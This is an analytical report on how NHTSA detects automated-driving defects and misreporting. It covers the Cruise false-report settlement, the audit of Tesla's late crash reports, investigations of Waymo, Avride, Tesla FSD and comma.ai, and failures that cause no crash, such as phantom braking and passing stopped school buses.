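NHTSA and Cruise signed the consent order on September 26, 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the agency's claim that it had knowingly left the dragging out of both reports. The law sets penalties by the day. If each report counts as one violation per day until Cruise corrected the account on November 3, the two reports add up to 54 days of violations, for a maximum penalty of about $1.4 million at the 2023 rate. NHTSA did not publish its own calculation, and the settlement also released Cruise from civil penalties over its other reports under the Order.

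Cruise reviewed those reports too and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also had to write a plan for complying with the Order and send NHTSA regular reports for at least two years. These reports had to cover its software updates, traffic violations, safety measures and mileage by zip code. The mileage would have filled a gap in the Order's data, but Cruise shut down within months.

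The criminal case ended in November 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which allowed prosecutors to revive the charge if the company broke the terms.

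Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's review, which found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but not the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The admission therefore deserves more weight, although a company may also accept a charge to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the review and for ensuring that the employees it held responsible had left.

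The two federal settlements cost Cruise $2 million and came about a year after the crash. California had suspended Cruise's driverless service in the state 22 days after the crash. The suspension was probably the greater deterrent, because the company's business depended on expanding that service.

### The audit of Tesla's late reports

ODI opened its audit of Tesla on August 19, 2025, after reviewing the company's reports under the Order. In the opening statement, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it listed 123 reports and wrote that Tesla had filed "numerous" reports "several months or more" after the crashes. Most were for crashes that Tesla had to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla told ODI that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

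Tesla may already have been filing some of these late reports around October 2023. Two of the listed reports have numbers just below and just above that of Cruise's report on the San Francisco crash. This dating assumes that NHTSA numbers all companies' reports in the order they arrive.

Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others a few at a time, on a rolling basis. Either method can make crashes seem to increase when they have not. Suppose a company has 20 reportable crashes every month, but from January to June a fault leaves half of them unreported, so NHTSA receives 10 reports a month. If the company files the 60 missing reports in one batch in July, along with July's 20, the monthly total jumps from 10 to 80. If it instead files 10 of them a month from July to December, the monthly total rises to 30 and stays there until the end of the year, which looks like a lasting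 increase in crashes.

Sorting the reports by crash date solves this only once the missing reports have arrived. Until then, the fault can hide a real problem. If a software update had doubled the true number to 40 in January, NHTSA would have kept receiving 20 reports a month and had no reason to suspect the update.

ODI sent Tesla detailed questions on September 25, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). It sent a revised letter on October 10, also titled NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). For each listed report, ODI wanted the date on which Tesla first had notice of the crash and the reason for the delay. It also asked for:

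- a history of outages since August 2021 that might have affected reporting;
- details of any faulty communication modules in the cars;
- an account of how Tesla searches its data for reportable crashes and detects failures in its reporting tools;
- confirmation that Tesla had finished searching the older data its systems had missed.

The questions about outages and modules matter because the deadlines run from notice, not the crash. If a faulty module never sent the data, Tesla may not have known about the crash and may not have missed a deadline. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its search tools failed to flag them, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice all along, since the Order counts information in any form. Tesla could reply that a company does not have notice of something no employee has seen. A "data collection" problem could mean either fault.

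ODI also asked about crashes that Tesla might not have reported at all. In the September letter, ODI wrote that it had received information alleging such crashes, and told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company knew of from consumer claims but had not reported. In the October letter, NHTSA dropped this demand and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits when its own data do not support them, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. ODI cited a news article about the crash; according to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Blaming the driver would not by itself excuse Tesla from reporting, because the Order also covers crashes in which someone only alleges that the automation was on.

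Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. At the time of the October letter, NHTSA still described the delays as "potential" and had not announced a violation or penalty. It is unclear what the agency has concluded since then.

### Penalties, audits and outside evidence

Cruise had the missing fact within hours and withheld it from its reports. If Tesla's account is right, the company did not see part of its own data in time, and nobody there decided to withhold anything. A fine suits Cruise's failure better than Tesla's, because it gives a company a reason to have the people who know the facts check its reports. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or the chief safety officer approve every filing.

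The threat of a fine can encourage a company to monitor its systems, but it cannot make the company correct a fault it has not noticed. The threat may also discourage disclosure. If NHTSA treated all 123 listed Tesla reports as late, penalties at the full current rate would reach the legal maximum of about $139 million in 41 days. That is nearly 100 times the simple maximum for Cruise's two reports, although Cruise admitted to a crime. NHTSA can settle for much less, but a company that finds a backlog of old, unreported crashes might still be tempted to hide them. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure would reduce that temptation, provided NHTSA had some chance of finding the crashes anyway.

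An audit can find late reports quite easily by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report, and ODI could have done this every month. But this check cannot reveal a crash that the company never reports, or a fact missing from a report that arrives on time. NHTSA needs evidence from outside the company to find unreported crashes, and often needs video to find missing facts.

Video was decisive in the Cruise case, but NHTSA had to ask for it and then watch it closely. Asking for video whenever an ADS vehicle hits a pedestrian would not be much work for either side, judging by the five such collisions in Cruise's records, though asking for it after every crash would be. For Level 2 cars, NHTSA would often get no video, because the manufacturer may not have received any.

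Emergency services are an imperfect check on a company's account. San Francisco's fire department announced that its crews had found a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle, but did not mention the Nissan. Cruise said that the Nissan had hit her first but left out that its own car had then dragged her, so someone who read both statements would not have learned about the dragging.

The press did better. It reported the dragging four days after the crash and alerted ODI to a fatal Tesla crash it could ask about. But reporters mostly follow up on deadly or unusual crashes, so they would probably miss most loss-of-traction crashes like those in the Autopilot data.

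## Waymo, Avride, Tesla and comma.ai: investigations opened on a few similar crashes

ODI opened the Autopilot investigation on only eleven crashes. It has since opened four other investigations of driving software on 17 crashes or fewer.

| | Waymo | Avride | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Comma.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 13, 2024 | May 6, 2026 | October 17, 2024 | September 21, 2026 |
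| Crashes at opening | 17 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Deaths in those crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated vehicles or devices | 444 | 200 | 2,410,002 | 30,000 |
| Vehicles or devices per crash | 26 | 13 | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| What the crashes shared | Gates, chains, parked vehicles | Unsafe lane changes, or not avoiding something ahead | Sun glare, fog or dust | A stopped, slow or merging vehicle in the lane |
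| Result | Recall after 12 months | Recall after 15 weeks | Engineering analysis after 17 months | Preliminary evaluation |

Avride had about 48,000 times as many crashes per vehicle as Tesla, so ODI was not waiting for a fixed crash rate before opening an investigation. The ratios are weak evidence of which system is safer, because the crashes happened over different periods and the Tesla figure covers only crashes in poor visibility.

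### Waymo: gates and chains

ODI began with 22 incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Seventeen were crashes that Waymo had reported under the Order. The other five involved no crash, and ODI found them in public sources. They included cars driving in the opposing lane near oncoming traffic and cars entering construction zones. None of the 22 incidents injured anyone.

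None of the crashes involved another vehicle that someone was driving. This avoids much of the argument over blame, because a parked car or a closed gate doesn't move into a vehicle's path.

The group was still broad and included both collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles and cases where cars seemed to disobey traffic signs and signals. Ten days after opening the case, ODI sent Waymo a letter listing seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told ODI about nine more between February and December 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

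NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) explained why crashes without injuries were worth investigating. Several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid," and some incidents happened near pedestrians. ODI had opened the case without needing a crash rate, but it wanted one to judge the risk, so it asked for monthly mileage in each area, with and without a human supervisor. It also asked for the software version in each incident.

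ODI also asked how Waymo deals with signs and barriers that move after it has mapped an area. Waymo's recall report attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, and gives no further cause. These could be two failure classes, because a car that fails to detect a chain needs a different fix from one that detects it and drives on.

Waymo wrote that it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the main fix on November 7, 2024, and had installed it on every car by December 26. It filed the recall more than four months later, on May 12, 2025. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, nearly three times as many as ODI had first counted, because the fleet had grown. By then Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles on the road and was providing over 250,000 paid rides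 a week, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Waymo said only that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers, not that it had eliminated it. The company owned all the cars and had already dealt with the fault, so it had no owners to notify or repairs to arrange, and the recall mainly put the fault on public record.

NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action. According to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, it cited its analysis of the data and two Waymo recalls, including one in 2024 that addressed a collision with a utility pole. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, described this as a finding of "no systemic safety violations." That seems too generous, because closing a case after the company has fixed a fault is different from finding no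 fault.

### Avride: lane changes

Avride is a much smaller developer whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber. All 16 crashes in the Avride investigation came from reports filed under the Order, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). The crashes happened in Dallas and Austin and caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. ODI listed 18 report numbers because three of them were versions of the same report.

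Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13624* describes a December 2025 crash in Dallas in which an Avride car traveling at 7 mph began to move into the right lane, where a heavy truck was driving straight ahead. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13616* describes another Dallas crash that month, in which the car came up behind a parked pickup at 20 mph and began to move left around it while a van was in the left lane. Either crash alone could look like an ordinary minor collision in city traffic, but together they suggest that the software was changing lanes without leaving room for vehicles already there.

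ODI reviewed video of every crash before opening the case, so it did not have to rely on the narratives. The videos showed cars changing lanes into or in front of other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. ODI wrote that this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence."

In all 16 crashes, an Avride employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, but did not prevent the collision. Avride acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that a sudden sideways move could leave the operator too little time to do so.

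Avride filed that recall on August 19, 2026, for 223 vehicles. It had released the main fixes between January and March and installed them on all the affected cars by April 27, nine days before ODI opened the investigation. These fixes restricted sideways moves and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict. Another update, which warns the operator of a possible collision, had reached 60% of the fleet by August 8.

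The investigation nevertheless seems to have made a difference. In June, ODI asked Avride about the crashes and any similar ones. Avride then reviewed the crashes together, along with records of near misses and of times when the automation disengaged. On August 13, its safety team identified the unsafe lane changes as a condition that the earlier updates had addressed, and its safety board decided on a recall the same day. Avride had apparently changed the software months before it treated the behavior as a possible safety defect.

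The recall report says ODI cited 21 incidents when it opened the case, but ODI's statement says 16. ODI's June letter also covered 21, so ODI may have added five after opening the case.

Avride's recall fix deals with sideways moves. In the videos, ODI also saw cars fail to stop for a vehicle ahead or hit an object partly in their lane, and the recall report describes no remedy for these failures. ODI had grouped all of them under "competence," which was useful for opening an investigation but too broad to be one failure class.

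Avride said publicly that its incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents. This is plausible, given the updates Avride was releasing at the time, but outsiders have no mileage figures to check it against. A falling rate also would not show that the earlier software was free of defects.

### Tesla: cameras that lose sight of the road

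Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), also a Level 2 system, steers on city streets as well as highways and relies entirely on cameras. In October 2024 ODI opened a preliminary evaluation of four crashes reported under the Order. In each, a Tesla using FSD crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

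Four crashes is a very small number for 2.4 million cars, and people driving ordinary cars also crash in fog. At this stage ODI knew that the crashes had happened in similar conditions, but not whether the software had failed in the same way each time. It set out to learn how FSD responds when visibility drops, whether there had been other similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

On March 18, 2026, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The opening statement, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. ODI listed the Order or the media as the source for seven of the crashes and Tesla as the source for the other two. None came from an owner complaint. ODI also planned to examine six more recent crashes that Tesla had reported under the Order.

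By then ODI had narrowed its suspicion to the software Tesla had added to detect when FSD's cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. In the crashes ODI reviewed, that software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

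This describes two failures. The cameras miss a hazard, and then the software does not warn the driver that the cameras are performing poorly. ODI alleges that the second failure is the defect. The nine crashes are therefore a much better candidate for a failure class than "crashes in bad visibility," because a working warning could prevent some of them even with the same cameras.

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 seven months later, on June 27, 2024. ODI has not published when Tesla received notice of the crash, so it is unclear whether the report missed the one-day deadline then in force. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software the day after it submitted the report. ODI opened its investigation less than four months after receiving the report, so a prompt report might have led to an earlier investigation, depending on when the other three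 reports arrived.

By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which suggests that it would not have been a complete remedy. When ODI upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also told ODI that limitations in its internal data and labeling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently. ODI thought this could have led to under-reporting, so there may be more crashes than the nine known ones.

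The case was still open on July 2, 2026, when ODI sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). ODI asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, along with video, logs and reconstructions of what the driver would have seen on the screen before each crash. It also asked how often the detection software had been right and wrong, and whether Tesla had adjusted the threshold at which the software reacts.

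If slight glare is enough to meet that threshold, the car may warn the driver or slow down when there is no danger, and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. If only severe glare meets it, the software may miss the conditions that lead to a crash. ODI asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking and whether those changes had made the software miss more real problems. It also asked why Tesla had changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

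To examine what drivers believed, ODI asked Tesla to assess a list of public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions." Such statements matter legally because a manufacturer that encourages drivers to trust a system in fog will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen that trust. Tesla had until August 12 to answer the questions and say whether it intended to file a recall.

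### Comma.ai: stopped vehicles

Comma.ai sells a $999 aftermarket device that owners mount on the windshield and connect to the car's electronics. The device runs openpilot, open-source Level 2 software that sends commands through the car's own controls. It works with more than 325 models from 27 brands, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026).

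ODI opened its investigation, PE26007, after five crashes into vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured a total of eleven others. ODI learned of the crashes from reports under the Order, a consumer complaint and contact with police, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

Comma.ai had reported at least one of the fatal crashes. In NHTSA's public files, Lambert found four of the five reports that ODI cited, but the fifth was not there. He quoted the company's own account of a February 2026 crash in Louisiana. Comma.ai may not have filed all five reports, since a carmaker may also have to report a crash involving its vehicle.

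In the Louisiana crash, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. This appears to match a crash that state police described, in which a RAV4 hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the RAV4 died, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch.

The circumstances closely resemble those of the early Autopilot crashes, but a common mechanism may be harder to find. The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, and ODI suspects that some of the other crashes also involved modified software. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论, explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, while on others it only steers and the carmaker's cruise control does the braking. It adds that a device can be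 switched on without controlling the car. ODI has confirmed only that the system was on or engaged during "multiple crashes."

Five similar crashes could therefore involve several different braking systems. If openpilot was at fault, comma.ai could release an update, but the developers of modified versions would have to adopt it. If a carmaker's cruise control was at fault, changing openpilot might not help.

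Comma.ai acknowledges on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's performance and that the software limits how hard it brakes. Drivers must stay alert and be ready to take over. But the company advertised "hands free driving for the car you already have," which ODI quoted when it opened the case. As with Autopilot, the dispute may depend on whether the company should have expected drivers to stop paying attention.

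### Why a few crashes were enough

Severity, one axis of ODI's risk matrix, explains much of why ODI investigated Tesla and comma.ai. But ODI opened the Waymo and Avride investigations with no deaths and only one alleged injury between them, so another factor must have mattered.

In those two cases, the circumstances pointed strongly to the software. A driverless car that hits a closed gate has made a mistake, even if human drivers sometimes do the same. Video can show such a mistake without any statistics, as it did for Avride's lane changes. It can also show that two crashes with similar descriptions had different causes, which is at least as useful when the group of crashes is small.

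Each crash is more informative when cars share software, because every car with the same version could make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo and Avride both estimated in their recall reports that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. With GM's truck wheels, one wheel could break while another was sound or carried a lighter load. When every car has the same fault, the number of crashes depends mainly on how often cars meet the situation that triggers it.

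A large fleet encounters even rare triggers often. If a fault causes one crash every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have about ten such crashes a year, and a fleet ten times larger about 100. In 2025 NHTSA opened another Waymo investigation after a single car drove around a stopped school bus, and noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

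This argument is weaker when the cars do not run the same software. Waymo's first seven barrier collisions happened over almost 17 months, and the company may have changed the relevant code in that time. The problem is greater for comma.ai, because openpilot runs on three generations of hardware and in hundreds of car models, sometimes in modified versions. ODI needs to know the exact software version each car was running before it can treat several crashes as repeated failures of one system.

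### Could the clusters be chance, or a result of scrutiny?

Anyone who searches enough crashes for similarities will find some. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving ADS between July 2021 and June 2025. If analysts sorted these into 200 combinations of maneuver, object and conditions, each would contain about seven on average. Seven collisions with chains or gates would therefore not be surprising, and would not by themselves be evidence that Waymo's cars were unusually bad at avoiding them.

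But chance can't explain why a particular car drove into a gate, and investigators with video and logs can check whether the same fault occurred each time, however the analyst first noticed the group. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, provide a limited test. They happened eight days apart, which may have been a coincidence. The NTSB investigated both and concluded in March 2026 that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to each. An agency other than NHTSA therefore found a shared cause, although overreliance is a broad cause and this is only one pair of crashes.

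The companies' own engineering work is stronger evidence that the clusters were real, because companies are unlikely to assign engineers to fix coincidences. Before ODI opened its investigations, Waymo was already trying to stop its cars from hitting chains and gates, Avride had restricted lane changes, and Tesla had begun to update its detection software. This work also makes ODI's contribution look smaller, since at least Waymo and Avride had found the problem themselves.

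The recalls are less convincing as evidence. Waymo and Avride had already installed the main fixes, so a recall cost them little and might help to end an investigation. Both companies wrote that they were filing to meet their reporting obligations. The recalls therefore do not show that either company would have accepted ODI's reasoning if the remedy had been expensive.

The complaint about scrutiny has more merit. Human drivers also hit gates and parked cars without prompting a federal investigation. Waymo held discussions with NHTSA about how to compare the risk of automated vehicles, and its driverless cars did better than human drivers in the IIHS study. ODI's attention also produced much larger counts. The Waymo investigation grew from 22 incidents to 367, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). This increase is poor evidence that Waymo's driving got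 worse, because ODI had asked for every contact with a stationary object that could have caused damage and every likely traffic violation while the fleet was expanding.

Still, scrutiny revealed those crashes rather than causing them. A company with a good overall record can have a fault worth fixing, which becomes more important as its fleet grows. The scrutiny objection is a good reason not to rank companies by how many investigations they face, but it hardly justifies ignoring a group of crashes with the same apparent cause.

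If ODI often mistook coincidences for defects, some of its investigations should end with a finding that the crashes had nothing in common. But the Waymo and Cruise cases, which ODI closed without ordering anything, both ended after recalls.

A third case involved Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla drive itself across a parking lot to its owner. ODI identified 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars, according to The Crash Report, a website that summarizes NHTSA's files. It closed the case in April 2026. No one had been injured, ODI considered the risk low, and Tesla had released six software updates during the investigation. There were six times as many crashes as in the Avride case, but ODI apparently did not consider minor parking-lot collisions serious enough to press for a recall.

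Weighing severity this way is sensible, though perhaps not consistent. Waymo's barrier collisions also injured nobody, and Waymo also updated its software during the investigation, yet only Waymo filed a recall. The higher potential danger on public roads may justify the difference, which may also reflect Waymo's willingness to file.

None of the three cases ended because ODI decided that the crashes were unrelated. But three cases are too few to estimate how often ODI groups crashes wrongly, and they leave out the groups of crashes that its screeners considered and dropped before opening an investigation. ODI does not publish those groups, so outsiders can't tell how often a few similar crashes turn out to be unrelated.

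## Phantom braking, school buses and blocked emergency crews: failures without crashes

ODI opened the Waymo, Avride, Tesla and comma.ai investigations mainly because of collisions. A car that brakes hard for a shadow, drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine usually doesn't hit anything. The Order covers only physical impacts, so companies don't have to report such failures, however often they happen. NHTSA has learned of them from car owners, schools, the press, online videos and sometimes the companies themselves.

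### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. Complaints about it began to rise in November 2021 among owners of recent Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars who were using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's closing statement on the case, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), ODI had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 695,000 cars.

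At highway speed, the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on sunny days with shadows across the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes.

Owners' complaints were enough to show that a problem existed, but ODI had to ask Tesla how big it was. ODI eventually counted 1,182 complaints in its own files, while Tesla had records of 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many. After ODI removed duplicates, the combined total was 25,900, so Tesla apparently had records of all but 169. ODI listed no incidents from early warning reports.

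NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it, citing a low demonstrated hazard. ODI had identified no collisions and judged that the braking did not bring the cars behind much closer. Rough arithmetic supports this. If a car steadily loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind doesn't react, the gap between them shrinks by 22 feet. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind is about 103 feet back. But the gap would shrink by another 22 feet for each further second without a reaction, and a tailgater might start only 50 feet behind.

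The files record no collisions in 25,900 incidents, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision at about 1 in 8,600 per incident. This follows from a rule for events that have not happened in a large number of independent trials: the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. The calculation assumes that any collision would have appeared in the same files, which may not be true. A Tesla owner who was rear-ended might report a crash and never mention phantom braking. A few of the Autopilot crashes that ODI set aside because another vehicle was at fault could have started this way.

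The complaint count is a poor guide to how often the braking happened. ODI found that complaints rose around the time of several media stories, the opening of the investigation and a Tesla recall over a related braking fault. An owner who ignored the problem in September might have filed a complaint in February after reading about it.

The cars themselves probably changed too. Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021 and began to rely on cameras alone, and ODI found that some of the company's data fitted that timing. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected braking, so publicity was encouraging complaints in the same weeks that the updates may have been reducing the braking.

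Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain part of the decline, but drivers may also have got used to the problem or stopped hearing about it. ODI did not publish the rate of unexpected braking per mile for each software version, which would separate these explanations much better than complaints can.

Even a real decline in false braking is not necessarily good news, because reducing it can also make the system miss more hazards. ODI raised this trade-off with Tesla in the poor-visibility investigation.

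### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street toward a bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its other side. ODI learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17, when it had only that incident on file, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). ODI thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

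By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and it asked the company to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped or planned to.

NHTSA also needed information that it had not received under the Order. In a December 3 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA's ODI asked Waymo for every citation, complaint and internal report about passing school buses. It also requested video of incidents that were "not reportable" under the Order, starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation. Finally, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a failure rate.

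Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles a week later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. The report lists no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

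The company noticed the problem without NHTSA's help. Its monitoring picked up what it regards as the first such event, also on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in these incidents. They installed a fix on all the cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

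In a letter quoted by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district wrote that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo had assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of the cars may not yet have received the updates, so those five violations do not prove that the fix failed.

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was "a school bus with active signals." The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

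This incident would look just like the earlier ones in a list of traffic violations, but its cause was different. The car waited and requested help, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Preventing that might require better training or a clearer view for the assistant, or a rule that no assistant can clear a car to pass an extended stop arm. NTSB investigators could tell the difference because they had video and a record of the exchange. The bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, and without them the violation might have gone unnoticed.

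On November 9, 2026, ODI opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. If those 19 are the ones Austin had counted by November 2025, at least 14 of them came before the fix, so for most violations to have come after it, there must be others the story doesn't mention.

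Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it.

A Waymo crash near a school shows that the Order treats failures differently when they cause an impact. On January 23, 2026, 11 days after the Austin incident, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day and filed the required report within five days, and NHTSA opened an investigation that month (NHTSA, 2026). The Order would not have required a report if a student in Austin had jumped out of the way in time.

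### Emergency scenes and closed freeway lanes

A reporting rule triggered by crashes can miss serious harm as well as near misses. If a driverless car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, its operator does not have to report it, because there was no crash.

In June 2023, a Cruise car stopped in the street a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco that had wounded nine people. Emergency crews got around it in the next lane, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (2023). By June 2026, Texas was tightening its rules after similar obstructions, with new requirements for licenses and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

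The following month, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency told developers to concentrate on fixing the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It did not give the number of incidents, name the companies or explain how it had found the pattern.

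NHTSA described the problem as an inability to detect such situations and respond properly, which probably covers several kinds of failure. A car that doesn't recognize a fire scene needs a different fix from one that recognizes it and stops in front of the fire engine. The fixes may also conflict with other goals. NHTSA wants cars to get out of the way, but Waymo's school bus defect arose because its cars were too ready to do that. A regulator that sees reports of only one of these failures could push a company toward the other.

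Incidents of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes came to light mainly through the company. On April 11, 2026, one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then allowed it again with new precautions. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that did not recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

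Five of the 13 entries are from one day and seven from another, so several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure. If so, the 13 entries amount to only a few independent tests of the software.

Waymo suspended freeway trips again, installed new software from June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered a section of U.S. Route 101 closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and a video spread online. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted freeway driving in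 other states.

If one of those cars had damaged its bumper on a barrier, Waymo would have had to file a monthly report with NHTSA, as it did when its cars hit gates and chains. Driving between two cones toward a road crew without hitting anything is arguably more dangerous, but the Order does not require a report of it.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had an internal reporting program and warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

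The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it an account of anything they thought unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts read the reports, call some of the people who sent them for details and then remove the names. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and put many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

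NASA has no power to punish people who submit reports, and the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. By the late 2010s the system was receiving around 100,000 reports a year.

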